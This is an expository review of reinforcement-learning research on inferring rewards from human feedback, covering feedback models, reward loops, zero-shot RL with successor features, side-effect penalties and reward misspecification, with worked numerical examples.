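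The learner still needs a value for β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so choices of one kind cannot determine β unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fixed the scale by first collecting five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the feedback was noisy.

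Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If Ben cares about the rug but picks the short route by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 3 becomes 98% sure that the rug doesn't matter to him. A robot that assumes β = 0.2 becomes only 57% sure, and a few more choices can correct it.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative early on, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people make many mistakes, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if β is the same for both.

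The set of options is harder to check than β because, for most kinds of feedback, nobody observes which options the person considered. Suppose Ben switches the robot off just before it steps on the rug. If the robot assumes that Ben never makes mistakes and could only leave it standing there, for a return of 0, or let it finish the short route, it will conclude that the rug penalty is at least 9. Ben's real penalty is 3, and he switched the robot off so that he could send it round the rug, for a return of 7.29. If the model had included that option, the robot would have correctly concluded only that the penalty is at least 1.71. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of options can lead to a wrong reward.

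### Praise depends on how well the learner is doing

People who praise or scold individual actions don't seem to base their feedback on a fixed reward function. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (an electric shock) to 50 (treats).

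Each worker saw the dog behave the same way in the first two rounds, and that behaviour depended on the worker's group. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged an identical first step, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

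| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

No Markov reward can reproduce this change of sign. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage function instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s. The advantage is the improvement over what the learner usually does. Suppose the coffee robot can also walk along the edge of the rug, which is worth 6.8 to Ben. If the robot has always crossed the rug, for a return of 6, the edge route has an advantage of 0.8 and Ben praises the robot for taking it. Once the robot has learned to go all the way round, for a return of 7.29, the edge route has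 an advantage of −0.49 and Ben scolds the robot for taking it, even though his reward function hasn't changed.

The advantage function fits the experiment only roughly. A dog in the alright group that took the detour again was repeating its usual behavior, so its advantage should have been about zero, but this group received the lowest average score. The alright and good groups both differed significantly from the bad group, but not from each other. People may compare the learner with what they hoped it would do by that stage, as well as with what it did before.

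The COACH algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and makes the latest actions more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage.

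An older algorithm called TAMER, which treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward, did worse on the same robot. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for the same behavior. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. The positive feedback therefore made the robot less likely to stay still, and it drove off.

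Adding more reward functions would not fix this, because a collection with fixed weights predicts the same mix of praise and criticism for a step regardless of what the learner did earlier. A collection with separate functions for bad, alright and good dogs could reproduce the scores in the table, and so pass the judgment test. But something would have to select the right function at each stage of training, and that choice would depend on the learner's policy. The advantage account needs only one reward function, with the policy as an extra input.

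Feedback depends on more than the learner's policy. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, describes feedback as dependent on a "feedback state", which includes the person's knowledge and tiredness, the interface, and the state of the agent. Language models that learn from comparisons may be less affected by changes in raters' expectations, because raters compare two responses with each other rather than with the model's past performance.

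### People use rewards as messages

Suppose Ana gives the coffee robot +1 for each step towards the desk and −0.5 for each step away from it. A person would easily understand that she wants the coffee delivered to the desk. But a robot that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, will never deliver it. When the robot is one step from the desk, finishing the delivery earns 1 and ends the run, while stepping back and forward forever earns (−0.5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1.

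*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people create such loops. Thirty-nine online participants trained 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step on a grid of nine tiles. The participants responded to each move on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (+1).

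Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing a loop that their own answers implied a dog would find worthwhile. One loop went up the path, back through the garden and round to the start, and its six steps earned an average total of +1.20. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they understood the trade-off but didn't seem to expect the dog to exploit it.

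The wording of the scale made little difference. In another experiment, half of the participants used only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a shock, and the other half only spoken ones. Loops appeared for 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the spoken scale. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

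People reduced their rewards as a single dog improved. After two days of perfect behaviour, the six-step loop still earned an average total of 0.67. After seven perfect days, that average was no longer distinguishable from zero, although each correct step on the path still earned some praise.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the dogs actually learned. Ho and colleagues assigned each of 180 people to train one of six learning algorithms over ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised rewards. The other two treated feedback as evidence of the behaviour the teacher wanted. They started with a set of possible target policies and gave more weight to those under which the praised actions were right and the punished ones wrong. Participants taught every type of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house.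 The others stayed outside and collected praise. Their teachers saw this but didn't cut the rewards for steps along the path any more than other teachers did.

All six algorithms learned the task when simulated teachers rewarded a dog highly only for entering the house and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards. The task itself was therefore not the obstacle, since one ordinary reward function was enough to express it. People, however, gave a different reward function from the simulated teachers.

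Adding more functions of the kind people gave would not help. If going round a loop earns more than finishing the task under every function in a collection, then any aggregation rule that ranks a policy higher when it earns more under every function will rank the loop above finishing. Taking a weighted average and taking the minimum are both rules of this kind. Averaging over participants did not remove the problem either, since +1.20 was already an average of 39 people's feedback.

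A collection of functions might be more useful as a set of hypotheses about how people teach. Each function would map a desired behaviour to the feedback a person gives, so it would not be a reward to maximise. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants gave feedback on whether each step was correct, while another 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction. Given the kind of teacher, a learner could interpret the same praise differently.

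These experiments used small grids and paid participants, and professional animal trainers might adapt better. The loops also arise only in tasks with several steps. Ho and colleagues point out that when the learner makes a single choice, maximising rewards and interpreting them as messages lead to the same behaviour. A language model makes a single choice in this sense if it receives one score for a whole response.

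### Separate reward models or a joint estimate

Even if every kind of feedback provides evidence about the same reward, a developer has to decide how to combine the different kinds. The simplest method is to average separate reward models, as Metz and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments with simulated feedback. They used ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. For each kind of feedback in each environment, they generated 10,000 examples from expert agents and the true reward.

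The six kinds of feedback were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. Several kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and in three environments some matched the expert agents. The two kinds based on descriptions usually did best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. For descriptions, the researchers grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the reward model each cluster's average true reward instead of a sentence. Few people could provide such precise information, so the result probably overstates how well people's descriptions would work.

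A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well agents trained on it performed. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward. In the Ant task, agents fell short of expert performance even though the correlation was high.

Metz and colleagues then combined all six reward models, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to those with more certain predictions. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average of the six. In Walker2d, where a different body learns to walk, it performed at or below that average. Preliminary tests suggested that combining carefully selected kinds of feedback works better than combining all six.

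Averaging can fail because separately trained reward models don't share a scale. If one model's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, the second dominates a plain average just because its numbers are larger. A model also returns a number for situations that its feedback never covered. If a reward model was trained only on demonstrations of the long route, its training data included nothing about the kitchen cupboards, but its output for them counts as much as the output of a model trained on hundreds of ratings of cupboard-opening.

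*MAVRL* avoids both problems with a joint estimate. A neural network gives each state and action a probable range of rewards instead of a single number, and one training objective adjusts these ranges to fit all the feedback at once. Each kind has its own formula for the probability of what people did:

- For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter.
- For demonstrations, people are more likely to take actions with a higher long-term value.
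- For ratings, people sort returns into grades by cut-offs, which need not be evenly spaced.
- For stops, the chance that a person intervenes grows as the agent's mistakes add up.

If ratings contain no evidence about a situation, they barely affect its estimated reward, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give a rating relative to a demonstration. However, this requires each formula to describe reasonably well how people give feedback.

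Performance in the table is on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The joint estimate uses all four kinds of feedback.

| Environment | Average of separate models | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a sparse reward | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar lander | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The joint estimate didn't always beat the best single kind of feedback. In the lunar lander task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, better than a policy trained on the true reward. When *MAVRL* kept the total amount of feedback fixed, using one informative kind often worked better in the grids than combining several, while in the other environments combinations did at least as well as the best single kind. Some of the original advantage therefore came from having more total feedback.

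Combining several kinds of feedback also offers some protection when one of the formulas is wrong. In two of the grids, the joint estimate kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier or less predictable than the model assumed, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were faulty. All the feedback, including the errors, was artificial. None of the four formulas makes a person's response depend on how the agent behaved in earlier runs, so the joint estimate doesn't solve the problem of changing praise.

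### What comments add

People do more than grade when they can say whatever they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people as teachers and learners in an online game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, whose values only the teacher could see. The teacher could then send any message. In some rounds, teachers made more than one type of comment.

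| Type of comment | Share of rounds | Example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 63% | "Not a good move" | Everything the learner just did |
| Descriptive | 34% | "I think Yellow is bad" | A feature, wherever it appears |
| Imperative | 6% | "Top left would have been better" | Something the learner could have done |

Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to simple praise as the learner improved. A system that accepts only scores would lose most of what they wrote at the start, when the learner knew least.

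Sumers and colleagues turned the comments into a reward function. A program first estimated how positive each comment was and which features it referred to. The learner then adjusted its weights so that the weights of those features added up to roughly the comment's positivity. Suppose the coffee robot goes round the rug, moves quietly and arrives late. "Good job" is evidence only about the sum of the weights for cleanliness, quiet and lateness. "I like it when you're quiet" is direct evidence about the weight for quiet, and it applies to every future errand.

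Two learners succeeded with live human teachers, one that took the comments literally and one that used a neural network trained to predict rewards from the comments. A third, which added assumptions about how people converse, performed almost as well as human learners. These assumptions help because literal meanings are often too broad. As Jeon and colleagues note, a robot told to keep out of the water could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

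How much comments speed up learning depends on what the score leaves out. In the shape-collecting game, each round had 124 possible sets of objects to collect, spread equally over four corners. A comment that names the best corner reduces these to 31, while "not a good move" rules out little more than the set the learner chose. The difference can be much larger when a robot has to put a cup in the one correct place out of 1,000. If it hears only "right" or "wrong", it will need about 500 attempts on average. With "further left" or "further right", it needs at most ten, and with a description of the place it needs one. This advantage grows without limit as the number of places increases. But a score that measured the distance to the right place would remove most of the advantage, so comments help most when scores are coarse.

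Whether it is better to give a learner instructions or describe what is valuable depends on how much the speaker knows about the learner's situation. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), instructions worked best when the speaker knew which state the learner would face, and descriptions worked best when the learner might face many different states. For example, an instruction to turn left at the sofa doesn't help the learner in another room, but a learner who has been told that the speaker dislikes wet rugs can still use that information there.

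Reward functions can represent much of this. A dislike of wet rugs becomes a weight on a feature, and rubrics keep several written criteria as separate scores. Facts about the world are different because they change what the learner should expect to happen, not what people value. If Ana tells the robot that the handle of the blue mug is loose, her preferences haven't changed, but the robot needs to correct its model of the mug. A designer could imitate the effect by penalizing the robot for lifting the mug by its handle, but the robot would then keep avoiding the handle after someone had mended it.

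## Which reward functions would prepare an agent for any goal a person might set?

No small set of reward functions prepares an agent for every goal. But an agent trained on a few well-chosen ones can often pursue a new goal immediately, if the new reward is close to a weighted sum of those it trained on. The best reward functions to train on depend on what people are likely to ask for, and most of the research makes assumptions about those requests instead of measuring them.

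### Practising before anyone states a goal

In RLHF, people give feedback first, and the agent then trains on the reward function that fits it. If they want something else later, the agent has to train again. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent trains first. It explores an environment and practises on rewards unrelated to anyone's wishes, and when somebody later supplies a reward function, it has to act well straight away. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, rule out fine-tuning, planning and any substantial computation once the reward is known.

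A common method uses successor features. It starts from basic features φ₁ to φ_d, each of which is itself a reward function. As with the reward features for individual people, it assumes that any reward somebody might want is roughly a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d, but here nobody has given feedback yet. For each policy it knows, the agent learns the return it would get if each feature in turn were the reward. These returns are the policy's successor features, ψ₁ to ψ_d. For a new reward with weights w₁ to w_d, the policy's return is w₁ψ₁ + … + w_dψ_d, so the agent can evaluate the policy without running it again.

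Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five cells, at positions −2 to 2. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. A person wants it in the middle cell, so the reward r is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The robot projects this reward onto its features φ by finding the weights w that give the weighted sum of features with the smallest average squared error over the cells. The solution is w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[rφ], where E is the average over the cells. The same calculation is used to fit a line or curve to points on a graph.

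| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the person wants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected onto a constant and position | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With position squared added | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

A straight line can only favour one end of the corridor over the other, so the best fit with the first two features is flat and gives the robot no reason to go anywhere. With position squared, the best fit is 0.486 − 0.143x², which peaks in the middle. If the robot starts at the left end and the discount factor is 0.9, its successor features lead to these estimates:

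| Policy | ψ for the constant | ψ for position | ψ for position squared | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the left end | 10 | −20 | 40 | −0.86 | 0 |
| Go to the middle and stay | 10 | −2.9 | 4.9 | 4.16 | 8.1 |
| Go to the right end and stay | 10 | 10.95 | 31.87 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The estimates are well off, but they put the policies in the right order, which is all the robot needs to choose one.

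An agent can also combine the policies it has learned. In generalised policy improvement, it takes the action with the highest predicted return under any of these policies. If the predictions are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as each policy alone. Universal successor features avoid searching through a list of policies by using a single network that takes the reward weights as an input and learns the best behaviour for each setting of them.

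### What the guarantee covers

The set of all weighted sums of the features is their linear span. If a new reward lies inside the span, and the agent has learned the successor features of the best policy for those weights exactly, it will act optimally. For a reward outside the span, Di Ventura and colleagues bound the lost return by

2/(1 − γ) × (the largest gap between the reward and its projection),

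plus terms for other errors. In the corridor, the largest gap is 0.51, in the middle cell, so the bound is about 10.3. Since no policy can earn more than 10, this guarantees nothing, even though the robot does find the best policy.

It would do badly for somebody who is happy with either cell next to the middle. This person's reward is 1 at positions −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, and its projection is 0.686 − 0.143x². The projection again peaks in the middle, so the robot goes there and gets a reward of 0. A separate feature for each of the five cells would solve the problem, because every reward that depends only on the cell would then lie in the span. Most environments have far too many states for that. Even a feature for every state could not represent goals that depend on the order of events, such as alternating between the two ends.

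The guarantee also requires the environment to behave as it did during practice. If the robot starts to slide on a newly polished corridor floor, its predictions of where each policy leads will be wrong. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a second set of weights that describes how the environment behaves. On a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, this method chose the right action 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a version of universal successor features.

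### The best features depend on the goals to come

If a designer can use only a few features, the sensible choice is the set that gives the highest average return over the rewards people will later ask for. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) finds that the same features are best by this measure for three kinds of random reward. The first assigns an independent random number to every state and action, the second rewards a single randomly chosen goal, and the third places several rewards and penalties at random.

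The best features are the reward functions that, relative to their size, give actions the largest advantages over the agent's usual behaviour. These functions therefore matter most for deciding what to do. A constant reward is useless by this standard because it gives every action an advantage of zero.

The best features depend on the discount factor. If it is close to 1, the agent loses little reward by travelling, so the features mostly need to distinguish good regions from bad ones. The best features then vary slowly across the environment, as position does along the corridor. If the discount factor is close to 0, only the next reward matters, and the best features distinguish between the actions available in one place.

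In a deterministic environment with a discount factor near 1, the best d features have an exact formula. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state and action to the next under the agent's usual policy, and let Δ = I − P. The features are the d eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues. Here Δ⁻¹ adds up the effects of all future steps, and the star stands for the same process run backwards. A popular earlier choice of features uses Δ + Δ*. Ollivier suggests that the similarity between the two formulas explains why the earlier choice had done well in experiments.

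These results hold only approximately, and only for policies that stay close to the agent's usual one. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the features. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025) drops the restriction to nearby policies, and the best features then do depend on which rewards the designer expects.

Any short description of a reward leaves something out, so different rewards end up with the same description and the agent must treat them alike. Its best policy is then optimal for their average. Suppose the corridor robot has only one feature, position. A reward in the middle cell has a weight of 0, and so does a reward shared equally between the two ends. If the designer assumes that people always want exactly one cell, a weight of 0 can only mean the middle, and the robot should learn to go there. If the designer assumes independent random rewards in every cell,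 the rewards with a weight of 0 average to zero, and the robot has no reason to move. Whether the robot does what a person wants therefore depends on the designer's assumption about people. The first assumption fails for a person who would accept either end, because the robot still goes to the middle.

Successor features implicitly make the second assumption, known as a white-noise prior. Ollivier proves that acting on the projected reward is the best use of given features, on average, if rewards in different states are independent. But the features that are best under this assumption can be narrow. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, and the discount factor is close to 1, the best single feature compares the rewards in just two states, and the agent goes to the better one. A robot that compared only the two ends of the corridor would never stay in the middle, even if a person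 wanted it there. When rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, this strategy earns 0.56 per step on average, compared with 0 for always going to the same state and 1.16 for going to the best of five.

If we assume that neighbouring states have similar rewards, checking two neighbours would tell the agent little more than checking one. The two states therefore move further apart, but the feature doesn't become any broader. Ollivier recommends training on a mixture of assumptions, including random single goals, but says it is unclear how much this helps.

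This theory also assumes that the agent knows the new reward exactly, which is a problem when the reward is learned from human feedback. The agent goes straight to wherever its estimated reward is highest and stays there. A reward model fitted to a few human comparisons may be highest in the wrong place, and the theory gives the agent no reason to hedge or ask for more feedback.

### Methods that learn their own features

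Forward-backward representations don't need features chosen in advance. They start from the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state after taking action a in state s. With s⁺ standing for the later state, the method approximates this measure by a product of two lists of numbers,

m(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺).

B describes the state the agent will visit, F describes where the agent is heading from its current state and action, and z specifies the policy. When given a reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of B(s) × r(s) over the states in its data. It then takes the action with the largest predicted return, F(s, a, z) · z.

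If the approximation were exact, this would give the best policy for any reward that depends on the state. In the corridor, lists of five numbers would be enough, with one number in B for each cell. With shorter lists, the agent can't represent some of the differences between states, so the errors are in the description of the environment instead of the description of the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors in a four-room grid with 104 states. Successor features made errors when the reward lay outside the span. Forward-backward representations avoided those errors but made others, and their total error was similar.

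A third approach, functional reward encoding, trains a neural network to compress each reward function into a short code, using a sample of states and their rewards. The agent learns a policy for each code. It trains on a mixture of single-goal rewards, weighted sums of state features, and the outputs of neural networks with random weights. The method allows rewards that aren't weighted sums of a few features, but rewards with the same code still share a policy.

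All these methods also depend on what the agent saw during practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) found that forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions that are missing from their data. In a maze, the predicted returns rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while the actual returns stayed low. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the data, the standard method reached neither of two goals, but a version that lowered its value estimates for unfamiliar actions reached both.

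### Practice tasks drawn from behaviour

Most of these methods draw the weights of their practice rewards at random, with every direction in feature space equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes most of the practice. A robot's body limits what it can do, so its possible behaviours differ in only a few directions. With many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to all of them, so the reward barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

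For a random task, the average variance in return between policies is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where each λ is the variance of the policies' successor features along one direction. If the λs add up to 10, the average is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000. The proof that it shrinks to zero assumes that each extra feature captures less and less of the variation in behaviour. At some point, the differences become smaller than the noise in training.

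Bendib and colleagues therefore took the practice tasks from the data. They cut recorded behaviour into 10,000 pieces of random length, added up the discounted features along each piece, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. The vector contains the weights of the reward that gives that piece its highest score. They then fitted a statistical model to all the weights and used it to generate new ones for practice. The rest of the training stayed the same.

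They tested the method on three simulated bodies: a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each had four test tasks, such as standing, running, jumping or doing a flip. Average performance rose by 20%, with better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar results in the other two. A further experiment compared several ways of choosing the practice tasks:

| Source of the practice tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
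|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Model fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

The gain for the four-legged robot is uncertain because the scores varied a lot between training runs. Whole recordings worked badly for it, probably because it seldom recovers from a fall and many recordings mostly show it lying on the ground. The largest differences appeared when the number of features rose to 750 or 1,000. Agents that practised on random weights then failed almost completely as the cheetah and the walker, while agents that practised on tasks from the data stayed fairly stable. Mixing random tasks back in made almost all the methods worse.

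### Do random rewards resemble human goals?

In a small environment, random reward functions can be enough. If each cell of the corridor gets an independent random reward, one reward function in five has its peak in the middle, so the robot will practise going there many times. But the four-legged robot's state has 78 numbers, and very few random functions of those numbers would reward it for standing upright. When Bendib and colleagues plotted random weights next to those from recorded behaviour, the two sets barely overlapped.

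Recorded behaviour is a better guide to what is possible, but not necessarily to what people want. The recordings came from an exploration algorithm that sought out unfamiliar situations. The test tasks, walking and running, suited the method because they are both physically natural and things people ask robots to do. Exploring a body's movements would never reveal what a goal such as "don't wake the baby" depends on. Recordings of people doing chores would bring the practice tasks closer to human goals, though the agent would also learn to pursue people's habits and mistakes. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data, and cannot help with rewards outside the span.

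For every test task, the experiments also gave the agent the exact rewards of 5,120 states, which is far more information than people usually provide about a new goal. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons could supply these rewards instead, but the agent would then inherit the model's errors. The benchmarks therefore test whether an agent can act on a reward it is given, not whether human feedback can supply that reward.

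### Goals that skill learning cannot reach

Some agents practise without any reward. They learn a set of policies, called skills, that are as easy as possible to tell apart by the states they visit. To do this, the agent maximises the mutual information between the skill and the state. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) examined whether such a set contains the best policy for every goal.

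Like Miura, Eysenbach and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted visits, here as the share of time it spends in each state. The possible shares form a flat-sided shape. For any reward that depends only on the state, some best policy lies at a corner of this shape, and every corner is best for some such reward. Each learned skill is at a corner, so a set of skills corresponds to a collection of rewards. But they prove that, in general, the skills miss some corners, however many the agent tries to learn. Beyond a certain number, it learns only duplicates.

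An unreliable lift with three buttons shows how this happens. The robot presses one button every minute, and wherever it is, it ends up on each floor with these probabilities:

| Button | Ground floor | First floor | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Somebody who wants the robot in the attic needs it to keep pressing button 3, which doubles its time there. But skill learning keeps only the policies furthest from the average of the skills, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If buttons 1 and 2 are equally likely skills, the average is 45%, 45% and 10%. Buttons 1 and 2 each have a divergence of 0.31, while button 3 has only 0.04, so the agent never learns button 3 as a skill. It would have learned to press button 3 from a single practice reward for being in the attic.

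Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average of the skills is the best starting point for adapting to the worst possible reward. Here, the best starting point minimises the sum of the return the agent loses and a penalty for moving away from that point. The proof assumes that the agent can adapt in one ideal step, without collecting data or estimating anything. The result also concerns the worst case, and people seldom choose the goals that are hardest for the agent.

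A smallest set of policies that covers every corner would prepare the agent for any reward that depends only on the state. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds such a set exactly.

### Random rewards that limit side effects

Random rewards can also help when the agent's goal leaves something out. For example, a person who asks a robot for coffee rarely tells it not to break the vase on the way. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue other, auxiliary rewards. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested this method in small grid worlds, where it tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward was not among the auxiliary ones.

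Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward as

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i after taking the action, or after doing nothing. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 0.1, the robot loses 0.3 for knocking over the vase if it could then get only 5 under that auxiliary reward, compared with 8 after doing nothing. An action that raised the 8 to 11 would bring the same penalty.

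Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They compared this agent with one that used the same training algorithm without a penalty.

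| Task | Damage to green patterns | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | More |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Fewer |
| Building, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing | About 75% | Similar |

A simpler penalty for any change to the grid reduced damage more on two of the tasks, but the agent earned fewer points. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned no points, because the grid kept changing whatever it did.

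Turner and colleagues suggest that one auxiliary reward can be enough because destroying things tends to lower the best achievable return under many rewards. If so, the loss would show up under almost any reward. But an auxiliary reward based on a random projection of the image, instead of the trained network, did little on three of the four tasks. They were also surprised by the results with four and eight auxiliary rewards, because adding more had reduced side effects in the earlier grid worlds. The idea that achievable returns rise and fall together across rewards therefore remains a hypothesis.

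The auxiliary reward contains no information about what people value. It protects their wishes only when the harm is a loss of options, as with a broken vase. Ben objects to the robot crossing the rug, but if the dirt washes out, the robot can still do nearly everything it could do before, so the penalty is small. The robot would need Ben's feedback to learn that he minds.

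## What happens when the reward people want is missing from the set?

When the reward people want is missing from the set, a problem called misspecification, the learner will usually settle on the candidate that fits their feedback best, and more feedback can make it more certain of that wrong choice. Some remedies keep the learner uncertain about anything the feedback never tested, while others have it detect that no candidate fits and ask people what is missing. Training several reward models helps only when the models make different mistakes.

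### Confidence in the wrong reward

Suppose the coffee robot considers only two reward functions for Cleo, one with no rug penalty and one with Ben's penalty of 3, and initially considers them equally likely. Cleo doesn't care about the rug but hates it when the robot carries coffee past a laptop, and neither reward function has a penalty for that. Each day Cleo leaves a laptop beside one route and picks the other route for the robot. Over 100 days, the laptop is beside each route 50 times, so Cleo picks each route 50 times.

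The long route returns 7.29 under both candidates, and the short route returns 9 without the penalty and 6 with it. If the robot assumes a rationality β of 1, the candidates predict:

| Cleo's choice | Without the rug penalty | With the rug penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 15.3% | 78.4% |
| Short route | 84.7% | 21.6% |

Each choice of the long route multiplies the odds in favour of the penalty by about 5.12, and each choice of the short route multiplies them by about 0.255. Together, one choice of each route multiplies the odds by 1.305, so fifty choices of each multiply them by about 600,000. The robot becomes practically certain that Cleo minds the rug. It takes the long route every day, and on half of those days it walks past the laptop.

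The learner favors the penalty only because it predicts a smaller gap between the routes, so the choices that contradict it count against it less. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that keeping a full probability distribution over rewards doesn't solve this problem, because the learner still finds the best candidate without checking whether any of them is right.

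The same thing happens with real robots. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further from her body. The robot's candidate rewards include its distance from the table but not its distance from people. The push happens to change its distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

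### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the reward instead of fixing β in advance. They treat a low β, which normally means that a person chooses carelessly, as a sign that the robot's candidate rewards cannot explain the person's choices. In Cleo's case, both candidates give every choice a probability of 50% when β = 0, which makes the 100 choices about 300 million times as likely as they are under the rug penalty with β = 1. The odds between the two candidates therefore stay even at β = 0, and the robot learns nothing false about rugs.

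When a person physically corrects a moving robot, the full calculation is too slow. The robot instead compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If ‖u‖² is 5 and ‖u*‖² is 4, the difference is 1. If ‖u*‖² is only 1, the difference is 4 and the estimate of β is a quarter as high. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table pushes it straight down, which is efficient. Someone trying to keep a cup upright may also lower the arm a little, but inefficiently. The robot then makes a smaller update when its features are less likely to explain the push.

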